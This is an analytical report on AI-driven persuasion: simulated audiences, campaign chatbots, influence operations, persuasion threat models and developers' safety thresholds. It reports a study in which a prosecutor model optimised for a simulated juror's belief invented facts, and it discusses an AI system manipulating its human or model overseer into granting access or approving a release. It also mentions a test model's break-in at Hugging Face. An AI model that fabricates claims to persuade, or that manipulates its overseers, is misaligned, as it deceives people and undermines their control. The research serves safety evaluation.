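Several teams have replaced the human data with a simulated audience, which makes training far cheaper. In *ToMAP* (2025), a model learns to produce the argument that most shifts another model's attitude. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) trains a persuader on a simulated user, re-estimating the user's apparent personality at every turn, and reports higher persuasion scores and slightly larger donations. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that a persuader trained on listeners with varied ways of reasoning changed simulated beliefs more than one trained only on ideally rational listeners. The first persuader learned to stress causes, anticipate objections and handle weak evidence carefully, and these tactics might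 well work on people.

The gains in these studies are in simulated persuasion. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) also tests its trained persuader on models not used in its training, and finds that the skill carries over. The persuader therefore didn't just learn a trick that works on one model, but it may have learned one that works on language models in general. These models learn from much of the same text and their developers train them to be agreeable, so a second model may well share the weakness that the persuader learned to exploit in the first.

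*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, June 2026) found such a weakness. The team first recorded 255 sessions in which people talked with a chatbot or took part in a control conversation. In most sessions, they asked for the person's belief after every message. About half of the people traced this way barely changed their beliefs. The rest shifted a long way early on and then drifted partly back. The team then put simulated people through similar conversations and added a deliberately useless persuader, which only repeated at every turn that the proposition was true, or that it was false.

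The repetition moved ordinary simulated people about 8 points further on a 100-point scale than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, the simulated belief ended at 3 per cent with GPT-5 and 92 per cent with repetition. Moore and colleagues also ranked the useless persuader with five leading models, and it came second on one type of simulated person and first on another. A campaign that used such a panel to pick its message could end up with a slogan that contains no argument.

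Moore and colleagues also built a simulated person that keeps explicit probabilities for the proposition and a few related beliefs, and adjusts them after each new claim. With this version, repetition ranked last. A language model judge rated its behaviour 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, against 80 for real participants and 65 for the ordinary simulation. But the new version was hardly better at predicting the final beliefs of real people who had started from similar positions. Its average error was 0.143, against 0.145 for the ordinary simulation. Moore and colleagues did not test repetition on people, and they leave to future work whether persuaders that do well on simulations also do well on humans.

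*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) comes closer to that comparison, because it tests the same environmental appeals on people and on two kinds of model participant. Only one of the appeals significantly strengthened intentions to act. It raised them by 0.008 among people, from 0.73, and by 0.097 and 0.144 among the two kinds of model participant, 12 and 18 times as much. The model participants also reported changes in their past behaviour, which no message can alter, and the researchers suspect that they were giving the socially desirable answer. Such a bias would distort a ranking of drafts if some made the desirable answer more obvious than others.

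### The missing trial

Nobody seems to have tested whether short political messages chosen by a simulated public persuade people more than drafts chosen at random, and cost may be the reason. If the simulation has an accuracy of 0.4 and chooses among ten ads as similar as those in the 2020 presidential race, the expected gain over a random choice is about 0.21 points in a survey. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier calculations, a trial would need about 140,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain. At $2.50 per person, the two groups would cost about $700,000.

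Teams that train models to persuade simulated listeners in conversation have a weaker excuse for not testing them on people. Detecting a gain of 2.3 points, like the one the human-trained reward model gave to open models, takes only about 1,200 people per group. Any of these teams could find out for a few thousand dollars whether the skill works on people.

### Optimising for belief and losing the truth

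A predictor that scores only belief gives a persuader no reason to be honest. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied the result in October 2026, with language models as both persuaders and listeners. They used records of 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. One model played the prosecutor and could draw only on a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror and stated its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was

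r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × f

where μ₀ and μ₃ are the juror's probabilities at the start and the end, and f is a score for using the right format. Nothing in it depends on the evidence.

After 100 training steps, a small prosecutor model raised a sceptical simulated juror's probability of guilt by 0.86, up from 0.49 before training. The juror started at 0.1, so the largest possible rise was 0.9. Meanwhile, the number of invented facts rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutor also began to use lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". A human juror would find that odd, but it suits a model that has to state a number and has learned to follow instructions. The tendency to invent facts carried over to two settings outside the training, house sales and nutrition advice.

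Some of the prosecutor's invented claims seem to come more from confusion than from lying. Wei and colleagues showed versions of the prosecutor its invented claims and asked whether they were true. Later versions accepted more of them as true, even though the inventions had become easier to spot.

Fabrication was among the tactics most strongly associated with changes in the simulated juror's belief, while the British trial found no sign that false claims helped to persuade people. The settings are too different for a firm comparison, and the British test of fabrication was weak. But a simulated public that believes whatever it reads would favour false drafts over true ones even where real voters would not, and the sender would then risk exposure without persuading more people.

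Honest senders can limit the damage. The best results came from combining instructions about acceptable tactics, training on a few clean examples, and scoring penalties for misconduct. Teaching the model to recognise fabrications did not reliably help by itself. These results also come only from conversations between models, and a sender willing to lie has no reason to apply the penalties.

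## Observed use by campaigns, vendors and influence operations

Campaigns and covert operations use AI to write messages, and a growing number of campaigns use it to hold text conversations with voters. There is much less public evidence that they choose messages by testing them on simulated publics. Most public information about such testing in the 2026 American midterm elections comes from consultants' forecasts, vendors' accuracy claims and warnings from within the industry. No campaign seems to have published a comparison between a message it chose and one it rejected based on simulated testing.

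### Simulated voters in American campaigns

Seven weeks before the midterms, Doug Sosnik, who advised Bill Clinton, and Sara Fagen, who worked for George W. Bush, spoke at Harvard about AI in campaigns. Pazzanese (2026) reports in *You like Ike. But AI will help campaigns figure how to ensure* that they expect polling firms to build "synthetic" groups of voters for testing messages. They think this will be especially useful for voters who avoid politics or are hard to reach by phone. These are predictions, and Sosnik expects 2028 to be the first AI campaign. Fagen thinks that an election or so later, a campaign will be able to send 20 million voters 20 million different campaigns at the press of a button. Tailoring has added little in experiments so far, so this automation might do more to save staff time than to win votes.

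Campaigns may use simulated audiences more often than the few public examples suggest. A staff member can ask a chatbot to react like an undecided voter without buying anything or telling anyone. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a seller of AI texting services explains that clients keep quiet because they want to protect their "secret sauce" and don't know how the public will feel about the tool. Clients of simulation companies probably have the same worries.

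Some people in the trade advise against relying on simulated voters. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), published in the magazine Campaigns & Elections, Allen Porter imagines a manager asking an AI model, the morning after a debate, which arguments worked. The model gives a convincing answer within minutes, though no voter has said any of it. Porter thinks plausible answers are more dangerous than ridiculous ones, which a campaign would notice. He also argues that simulation suits politics less well than consumer research, because political opinions change faster than opinions about a household product, which may barely change in six months. He accepts that the predictions can be useful.

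Novelli and colleagues would let parties use simulations to sort draft messages, but not to learn how voters form their political views by talking to one another. They want simulations to draw on more real voter data as the stakes rise, and they want the riskiest decisions tested on people before the party acts. They also warn of "results shopping", in which a faction repeats a simulation until it gets the answer it wants. Parties already misuse human focus groups in similar ways, but cost limits how often they can repeat them. If two drafts are equally good and each simulation is equally likely to favour either, a faction that runs five independent simulations has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one result that favours its draft.

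Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, raised a different concern with Karpas. If politicians learn from AI what the public supposedly thinks and then repeat it to the public, the invented opinions could start to shape what people actually think.

### Vendors' accuracy claims

Accuracy figures for simulated respondents often measure agreement with survey answers, which is not what a campaign or advertiser wants to predict. PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive reported in 2025 that their simulated consumers reached about 90 per cent of the reliability of human surveys. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the benchmark was hypothetical. It came from 57 surveys in which 9,300 people rated ideas for personal-care products without having to buy anything, so the figure doesn't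 mean that the method predicts purchases with 90 per cent accuracy. Different product ideas are also probably easier to tell apart than ten drafts of one political message.

Forecasting an election is a harder test, because the result can't be in the model's training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* used a recent OpenAI model to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states and finalized its forecasts five weeks before the vote. The forecasts of the margin between the two parties had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. They were right about the winner in 9 of the 14 states, one fewer than the polling averages.

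Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it stood to gain from this result, and 14 races are too few to show that the polls were reliably better. The simulated voters were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. These groups overlap heavily with the hard-to-reach voters whom Sosnik and Fagen want to simulate. A simulator that misjudges these voters' preferences might still rank messages for them correctly, but a campaign would have few real answers to check the rankings against.

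### Text conversations as a source of feedback

Chatbots that text voters exchange messages with real people, not a simulated public. A human usually writes the opening message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, a company that makes these chatbots, builds them from a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). The chatbot records what voters say they care about, and the campaign can use this in later messages.

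Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that target, according to NPR. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes one candidate who signed up despite being "personally pretty against AI". Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters.

Companies report how many people they reach but not how many they persuade. Vector Political told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. It also said that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, far more than the roughly 1 per cent who replied to a chatbot in the Wisconsin Supreme Court race. The figures may not be comparable, since a campaign can text the same person several times and some replies only ask it to stop. The Wisconsin chatbot targeted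 undecided voters on behalf of Chris Taylor, who won. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes the race as lopsided, so her victory does not show whether the texts helped.

These conversations could still provide better feedback than a simulation, because the voters live in the right place and have heard this week's news. If a campaign had sent one opening line to half of the 1.1 million people texted in Wisconsin and another to the rest, it could have distinguished a reply rate of 1.00 per cent from one of 1.04 per cent, although replies, like clicks, do not measure votes.

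To test persuasion, the chatbot would have to vary its arguments at random and then ask people how they intend to vote. Suppose it divided 10,000 people equally among ten arguments that differed as little as the 2020 presidential ads, and everyone answered the final question. If individual answers varied as much as in the earlier calculations, the test would have a ranking accuracy of about 0.47, slightly better than Swayable's 0.41 for those ads. But Vector says only 10 to 20 per cent of people who respond go on to exchange ten or more texts. If 15 per cent reached the final question, the accuracy would fall to about 0.20, even before allowing for the chance that some arguments drive opponents away. The vendors in NPR's report talk about listening to voters and don't mention randomised tests of this kind.

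Disclosure could also affect the number of replies. California and North Dakota require a campaign to tell recipients in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. The label made no difference to persuasion in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but their participants had already agreed to a conversation. Voters who receive an unexpected text may ignore it. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, considers it unethical to use generative AI to talk to voters. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, worries that a chatbot could give false information or say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both work for competing texting services, but Rifkin's objection also applies to testing, because a chatbot that improvises may not deliver the argument the campaign meant to test.

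### Influence operations that used AI

AI developers' threat reports give the most detailed evidence of covert use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a network that promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads rather than whether it changes anyone's mind. The scale runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six.

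| Operation | What AI did | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts and posts, scored staff articles | 4 |
| French advertising agency selling influence | Wrote or rewrote articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Turkish company's platform for Malaysian elections | Helped build voter targeting and a fake account network | 2 |
| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonated an activist, profiled people in Iran | 2 |
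| Kenyan political campaign | Wrote tweets in batches of 50 | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | Wrote social media posts and replies | Low 3 |

None of Anthropic's case studies describes an operation that tested messages on a simulated audience. The Iranian network had some of the data needed to simulate one. It collected data from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people in Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. It also gave Claude about 8,400 of the activist's posts so that it could copy his style in live conversations with his contacts. The network used the data to tailor and deliver messages, not to predict how people would react to different versions of a message.

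Other operations measured success in ways that would mislead anyone trying to improve a message. In the Central African Republic, the operators scored staff articles on criteria that included political loyalty, and used the scores to help decide whom to dismiss. The Malaysian platform targeted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies and tracked likes and views, but its operators could also set how many artificial views each politician should receive. A program that used those numbers to select messages would be counting activity from the operation's own fake accounts as audience response.

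Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. It reached its widest real audiences through state media, such as radio and television. For operations like these, small audiences are a bigger problem than weak wording. One post written with Claude for a Russian outlet in Moldova got about 2,000 views on Telegram. At the rate estimated for American television ads, 150 votes per million viewings, those views would yield 0.3 votes, or 0.4 if the post were 30 per cent more persuasive.

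The people behind the Burke Institute seem to have put more work into who the messages appeared to come from than into their wording. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some with false authors. The site also published a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good. Social media posts usually got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Other operations choose topics closer to the AI industry. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two such groups of accounts, both probably from China.

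AI developers' threat reports cover a biased sample of influence operations, because a developer sees only those it detects on its own service and misses any that run a downloadable model privately. The developer may also shut down the operations it detects before they find an audience, which makes the average operation look less effective than it might have become. The absence of simulated testing from these reports is therefore only weak evidence that covert operations don't use it.

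### Plans to simulate a target audience

The clearest official interest in simulated testing comes from the American military. The Intercept (2025) obtained a document in which US Special Operations Command asks for AI that can write propaganda and "test operational campaigns against agent-based replicas of individuals and groups". The document is not evidence that the command has such a tool or has used one.

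The most widely discussed foreign case is GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company. *The GoLaxy Documents*, from the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security, preserves 399 pages of the company's internal documents that Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson brought to light. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), GoLaxy grew out of an institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) counts it among several for-profit firms that help the Chinese Communist Party influence opinion abroad. Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control.

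The claims about what GoLaxy can do come largely from the company itself. According to a New York Times report in the AI Incident Database, GoLaxy has privately claimed that a "Smart Propaganda System" can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government and target individual internet users. The documents include profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other figures, according to Defense One. These profiles are evidence that the company collected information, but not that it sent anyone a message.

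Evidence of actual use is weaker. Goldstein and Benson write in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that GoLaxy has already deployed its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan and may be preparing to expand to the United States. Nobody has published a measurement of GoLaxy's effect on opinion, and Lawfare lists measuring effectiveness as a fundamental challenge. Taiwan's voters elected Lai Ching-te in 2024 despite Beijing's opposition, but he might have won by more without interference.

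GoLaxy's personas also have a different purpose from simulated respondents. The Record describes fake people, each made to talk to a single real target, whereas simulated respondents stand in for the audience when messages are tested. A detailed profile could help with both, but evidence that a company creates convincing fake accounts doesn't show that it can predict how their audience will react.

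The best measurement of covert AI persuasion comes from an academic trial by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot covertly argued about basic income. They found only a tiny effect after eight weeks, and none of the seven weekly surveys before then detected any. The researchers had piloted the instructions on paid respondents and replayed participants' earlier conversations to see how often the chatbot would raise the subject. They expected nearly everyone in the treatment group to encounter it at least once, but this greatly overestimated its reach. An operator who rehearsed only with simulated voters would have even less evidence for estimating how many people would hear the message.

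### Cambridge Analytica and the missing control group

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, became famous for persuasive powers that nobody had demonstrated. It acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz and later worked for Ted Cruz's and Donald Trump's presidential campaigns. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted that it had four or five thousand data points on every American adult and matched ads to people's personalities. When the data scandal broke in 2018, many critics believed these claims and credited the company with Trump's victory.

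Britain's Information Commissioner's Office reported in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used common commercial methods. The company's models had some success with the people whose data trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of its staff doubted its claims. The company did misuse personal data, but this does not prove that its ads changed votes. Proving that would have required comparing people who saw the ads with similar people who did not.

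Sellers of AI campaign tools can create the same impression without lying. If 50 campaigns in evenly matched races buy a useless product, about 25 will win, which gives the seller 25 success stories to advertise. The buyers may also be richer or better organised than their opponents, in which case even more will win. Covert contractors have less to fear from comparison, because their clients can't publish a failure without exposing themselves. A client may not know that an operation failed, since counting posts and views is much easier than finding out what readers came to believe.

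## Consequences for persuasion threat models and safety thresholds

A threat model sets out who could cause a harm, by what means, and what limits them. Critics of Cambridge Analytica named the company and its method, but nobody had measured the limits. For a sender that chooses messages with a simulated public, the limits come down to one multiplication:

extra people persuaded = people reached × field effect of an average message × selection gain

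The selection gain is the chosen message's advantage over a random draft, as a share of the average effect. It equals ρ × (τ/μ) × m(K).

### From people reached to extra votes

The table works through this for a campaign seeking votes in a partisan general election.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1 million | 10 million | 42 million |
| Field effect of an average message | 0.015 points | 0.125 points | 0.57 points |
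| Ranking accuracy (ρ) | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Spread relative to average effect (τ/μ) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Drafts (K) | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Selection gain | 5% | 12% | 51% |
| Votes from an average message | 150 | 12,500 | 240,000 |
| Extra votes from simulated selection | 7 | 1,540 | 123,000 |

The evidence behind these inputs varies in quality. The two smaller audiences are round numbers, and the largest, 42 million, is the reach of a month of YouTube advertising in Chen and colleagues' calculation. The lowest field effect is Hewitt and colleagues' figure for one television exposure. The other two are Kalla and Broockman's best guess for campaign contact, one voter in 800, and their upper limit, one in 175. The lowest ranking accuracy is the most pessimistic estimate for GPT-4, the middle value of 0.2 is a guess, and the highest is roughly what Swayable's tests on people achieved for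 the 2020 presidential ads. All three cases assume that survey rankings also hold in the field.

In the middle case, simulated selection makes the message 12 per cent stronger and gains one extra vote for every 6,500 people reached. This is between the 6 and 32 per cent increases in strength that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for commercial and open models with a reward model trained on people. The high case is much less plausible because it requires the most favourable value for every input at once. The gain could also be smaller than in the low case, since a simulator that ranks messages no better than chance adds nothing.

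The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Extra votes at its low value | Extra votes at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 154 | 6,470 |
| Field effect | 185 | 7,040 |
| Ranking accuracy | 616 | 3,080 |
| Number of drafts | 1,540 | 2,510 |
| Spread relative to average effect | 1,540 | 1,960 |

Reach and the field effect each change the result about fortyfold, but ranking accuracy changes it only fivefold. A campaign knows roughly how many people it can afford to reach, so the field effect is the biggest unknown. A perfect simulator (ρ = 1) would raise the middle figure only to 7,700 votes. The chosen message would then be 62 per cent stronger than the average one but would gain only one extra vote per 1,300 people.

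Suppose a state has 3 million voters and the losing campaign trails by 0.7 points, or 21,000 votes. If the campaign reached every voter, simulated selection would win it about 460 more voters in the middle case. Even if all of them switched from the other side, the margin would shrink by only 0.03 points. With the high inputs, it would shrink by 0.59 points, still less than the 0.7-point deficit.

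### A campaign that already tests on people

A well-funded national campaign should compare the simulator with its existing tests. A test that shows ten drafts to 717 people each, and is as accurate as the 2020 presidential tests, gains the campaign about 3,160 votes in the middle case. Replacing that test with the simulator would save about $20,000 and lose about 1,600 votes. Spending the savings at $200 per vote would recover only about 100 of them.

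Using both methods on the same ten drafts would add about 250 votes to the human test's gain, if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Having the simulator screen a hundred drafts and then testing the best ten on people would add about 1,600 votes. The second estimate assumes that the extra drafts cost nothing, as with text messages, and differ as much as finished ads do.

This campaign would test its messages on real people anyway, so a simulator mainly helps it choose which ones to test. The simulator adds a modest threat, and the campaign's opponent can buy the same tool.

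### Small and covert senders

A sender with no other way to test messages gets the full 12 per cent gain from simulated testing, but usually reaches a much smaller audience. If a message reaches 100,000 people, the average one persuades 125, and using simulated testing to select the message adds 15. Most of the covert operations that AI developers have described struggled to reach any real audience.

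Votes may also be the wrong measure for such an operation. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, point out that Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust. A covert sender could use a simulated public to rank posts by how much distrust they cause, but would have even less field data to check that ranking than to check one based on votes.

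### Low-information contests and public health

The estimate changes most where voters know little and the ballot carries no party label. In North Carolina, canvassers' leaflets moved support by about 9 points in a nonpartisan court race. With an effect that large, a campaign reaching 100,000 people would win 9,000 votes with an average message. A 12 per cent selection gain would add 1,100, almost as many as the middle case yields from 10 million people. The 9-point effect comes from one trial, and nobody knows how much messages differ in such races. But even a third of that effect would make a local contest a better target than a national one.

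Every person who refuses a useful vaccine because of a false message adds to the harm, whereas changed votes affect an election result only if they exceed the margin. If the middle case applied, a false message that reached 10 million people would deter 12,500 of them from vaccination, and better message selection would deter another 1,540. However, this calculation uses a field effect from election campaigns, and the effect of a false health message could be several times larger or smaller.

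*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think health is a harder subject for AI persuaders. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in conversations about public policy, investments and food supplements, and it was least effective on supplements. Without instructions to manipulate, it strengthened people's existing preferences less often than one-sided information cards did. The researchers suggest the model's health safeguards may have made it repetitive. The cards also included purported focus-group reviews, which may have made them unusually convincing. The supplements were fictional, so the result may not apply to vaccines, which many people already have strong feelings about.

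The same study warns against applying one country's results to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. All the field effects in the estimate come from the United States.

### Sustained pressure on a few people

Evidence from mass campaigns is of little use for judging attempts to manipulate particular individuals, such as an official, a journalist or an employee who supervises an AI system. The main obstacle for a campaign is getting people to pay attention, but the employee has to read what the AI system writes.

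It also matters less that persuasion fades when the target is an overseer rather than a voter. A voter has to stay persuaded until election day, but an overseer may need to be persuaded for only the minute it takes to grant access or approve a release. The large effects that researchers measure immediately after a conversation may therefore be a better guide to the risk with overseers than the small effects that remain months later.

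An attacker may also need only one success. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 800 chance of working, a rate that would hardly matter in an election. After 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 71 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent, because an overseer who notices one will be more suspicious of the next and may shut the system down. Logging and reporting failed attempts is therefore especially valuable.

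Chatbots may become more persuasive with repeated contact. Chen and colleagues expect this to happen as users form one-sided attachments to them, though Velez and colleagues found no such increase over eight weeks. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the AI was most effective on investments. One of their explanations is that conversation drew people further into the technical details than the cards did. An overseer who asks an AI system to explain its own work is in a similar position, though overseers are trained, can consult colleagues and have reason to expect deception.

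Simulation helps less when the target is a single human overseer, because one person's response is harder to predict than an average. But if the overseer is a language model, an attacker with a copy of that model has a simulated audience identical to the real one, so the usual doubt about whether the simulation resembles the target does not apply.

### Cost, speed and secrecy

Some would argue that simulated testing matters more because it lets more senders test cheaply, quickly and in secret than because it makes messages stronger. How much the low cost matters depends on the size of the audience. At $200 per vote, the $20,000 human test pays for itself in the middle case only if the sender reaches more than about 310,000 people. For smaller audiences, the human test costs more than its gain is worth, while a free simulator still offers a gain.

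That gain is still only 15 votes for a sender that reaches 100,000 people. A thousand such senders would gain 15,000 votes in total, but many of those votes would cancel out unless the senders all work for the same side. The low cost of testing lets more senders do it, but doesn't give any one of them much power.

Speed is valuable when a campaign has to answer an attack the same day. But a simulator is probably least reliable about events after its training, so its results are likely to be more doubtful when speed matters most. Secrecy matters most to a covert sender, but simulated testing can hide only the preparation, because the finished message still has to reach the people it is meant to persuade.

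For small and covert senders, cost and secrecy therefore matter more than effect size because they determine whether any testing happens. For a large campaign, the added persuasion is worth far more than the money saved on testing.

### AI swarms that test on real people

In a 2026 *Science* paper, Schroeder and colleagues describe malicious AI swarms, a threat that needs no simulated audience. A swarm is a group of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories that pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content. The accounts adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. With enough feedback, a swarm might run millions of small tests on real users and spread the winning versions at machine speed.

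This would remove a basic weakness of simulation, because the swarm would learn from the people it wants to influence. But it would mostly learn what makes them reply, like or share, and engagement is a poor guide to persuasion. It would also need a great deal of human attention. If one version of a post draws replies from 1.0 per cent of viewers and another from 1.1 per cent, a test needs about 163,000 viewings of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A million such tests would take more than 300 billion viewings. A program could manage with fewer by pooling weak evidence from many tests, but the number of viewings would still limit how much it could learn.

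Schroeder and colleagues' stronger argument is that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. Thousands of apparently independent accounts could make a fringe view look like the majority's. The trials of ads and chatbots described so far do not test this, because each exposes people to an open campaign or a single persuader. A swarm could also do harm without persuading an average voter, by harassing a politician or journalist until they withdraw from public life, or by filling the web with text meant for the training data of future AI models.

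Chen and colleagues, who were otherwise reassuring about chatbots, also accept that flooding social media might prove more cost-effective than the conversations they tested.

Sceptics can cite an example from the swarm paper. In Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute the operation's limits partly to the cost and slow pace of human staff. But faster writing alone would not have spread the posts beyond that 1 per cent. A swarm's accounts would still have to evade detection systems and win an audience on platforms already full of competing content.

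Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional, noting that people may move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news outlets. They do not measure a swarm's effect on votes or beliefs, so they identify a plausible way to increase reach without showing how large the effect would be. If a swarm enlarged a covert sender's audience tenfold, that would matter far more than a 12 per cent improvement in the wording of its messages. A later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), examines the risks for democracy and development in Africa, where none of the field trials behind the estimate took place.

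### OpenAI's treatment of persuasion

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which dangerous capabilities to measure and guard against before releasing a model. The first version, released as a beta, tracked persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, April 2025) dropped persuasion and changed the tracked categories to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

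OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. It handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reports that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion from the tracked risks. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that key risk areas were "being downgraded and excluded".

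For mass campaigns, the estimate largely supports OpenAI's decision. Persuasion by these campaigns is plausible but hard to measure in the field, small in the middle case, and an extension of what campaigns already do. Its effects also tend to fade. The criteria weigh against that decision for an AI system that talks an overseer into an irreversible step, because that would be new and the damage could be immediate.

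OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons, neither related to persuasion: the cyber capability of a model named Astra, and an unreleased model's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, and does not appear to have published a replacement since.

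Legal obligations have meanwhile led OpenAI to address persuasion again, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI has set risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

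Monitoring has an advantage, because only real-world use shows how many people an operation reaches. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services, and even there it may miss a sender who tests messages in small, innocent-looking batches.

### Google DeepMind's threshold and the European rules

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its safety framework. It told Axios that its new evaluations included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Under the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and severe additional harm could reasonably result, compared with a world without generative AI.

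The company calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. The April revision introduced lower warning levels for weapons and misalignment, but not for manipulation. The framework also puts models that undermine human control in its misalignment category, so a model that manipulates its overseers could fall under different rules from one that a person uses to manipulate voters.

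The manipulation threshold concerns people who interact with the model. A sender who uses a model to rank a thousand leaflets and prints the best one might never reach that threshold, because no voter talks to the model. Akbulut and colleagues, whose work supplies the evaluation method, say they did not assess AI as a tool for producing content for influence campaigns.

The nine studies had 10,101 participants. Some talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while others read the one-sided cards. One version of Gemini was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another had a hidden persuasive goal but was told not to deceive. Participants could then act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

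On public policy, both versions changed beliefs and won petition signatures more often than the cards did, but neither significantly increased donations. Explicit instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies containing manipulative tactics from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent without making the model detectably more persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. A safety test that only counted such tactics could therefore rank a more dangerous model as safer. Gemini also used more of these tactics in simulated conversations than with real participants, which is a reason not to replace real participants with simulated ones in such tests.

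The European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues write that the Act and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI that accompanies it both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. Their own approach also counts attempts, partly because an ethical experiment can't cause significant harm. An outcome test is difficult to apply to messages selected by simulated audience testing, since each message may be lawful and nearly harmless, and any damage would come from small effects on millions of people.

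Similarly, the numerical examples in OpenAI's governance framework (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident) don't cover an election decided by a few hundred votes.

### What an evaluation should measure

Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for rating its o1 model a medium persuasion risk based mainly on how persuasive people thought its messages were, rather than on changes in attitude. A useful evaluation would measure, after a delay, how much more the model changes real people's attitudes than existing tools do, and combine the result with a realistic estimate of how many people its messages would reach.

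If a new model is no more persuasive than one that anybody can download, releasing it adds little danger. But a developer who compares each model only with the last could miss a gradual increase. Ten releases, each 5 per cent more persuasive than the last, would together add 63 per cent. An evaluation should therefore report how a model compares with both the best tool already available and a fixed baseline, such as an ordinary campaign ad.

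The delay before measurement matters because immediate effects can be many times larger than lasting ones. Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and actions in the same session and then debriefed participants. Debriefing is the ethical course, but it makes it hard to tell from a later measurement how long the manipulation lasted. Researchers could follow people for longer if they used accurate arguments on ordinary political questions, though they would then learn less about deception.

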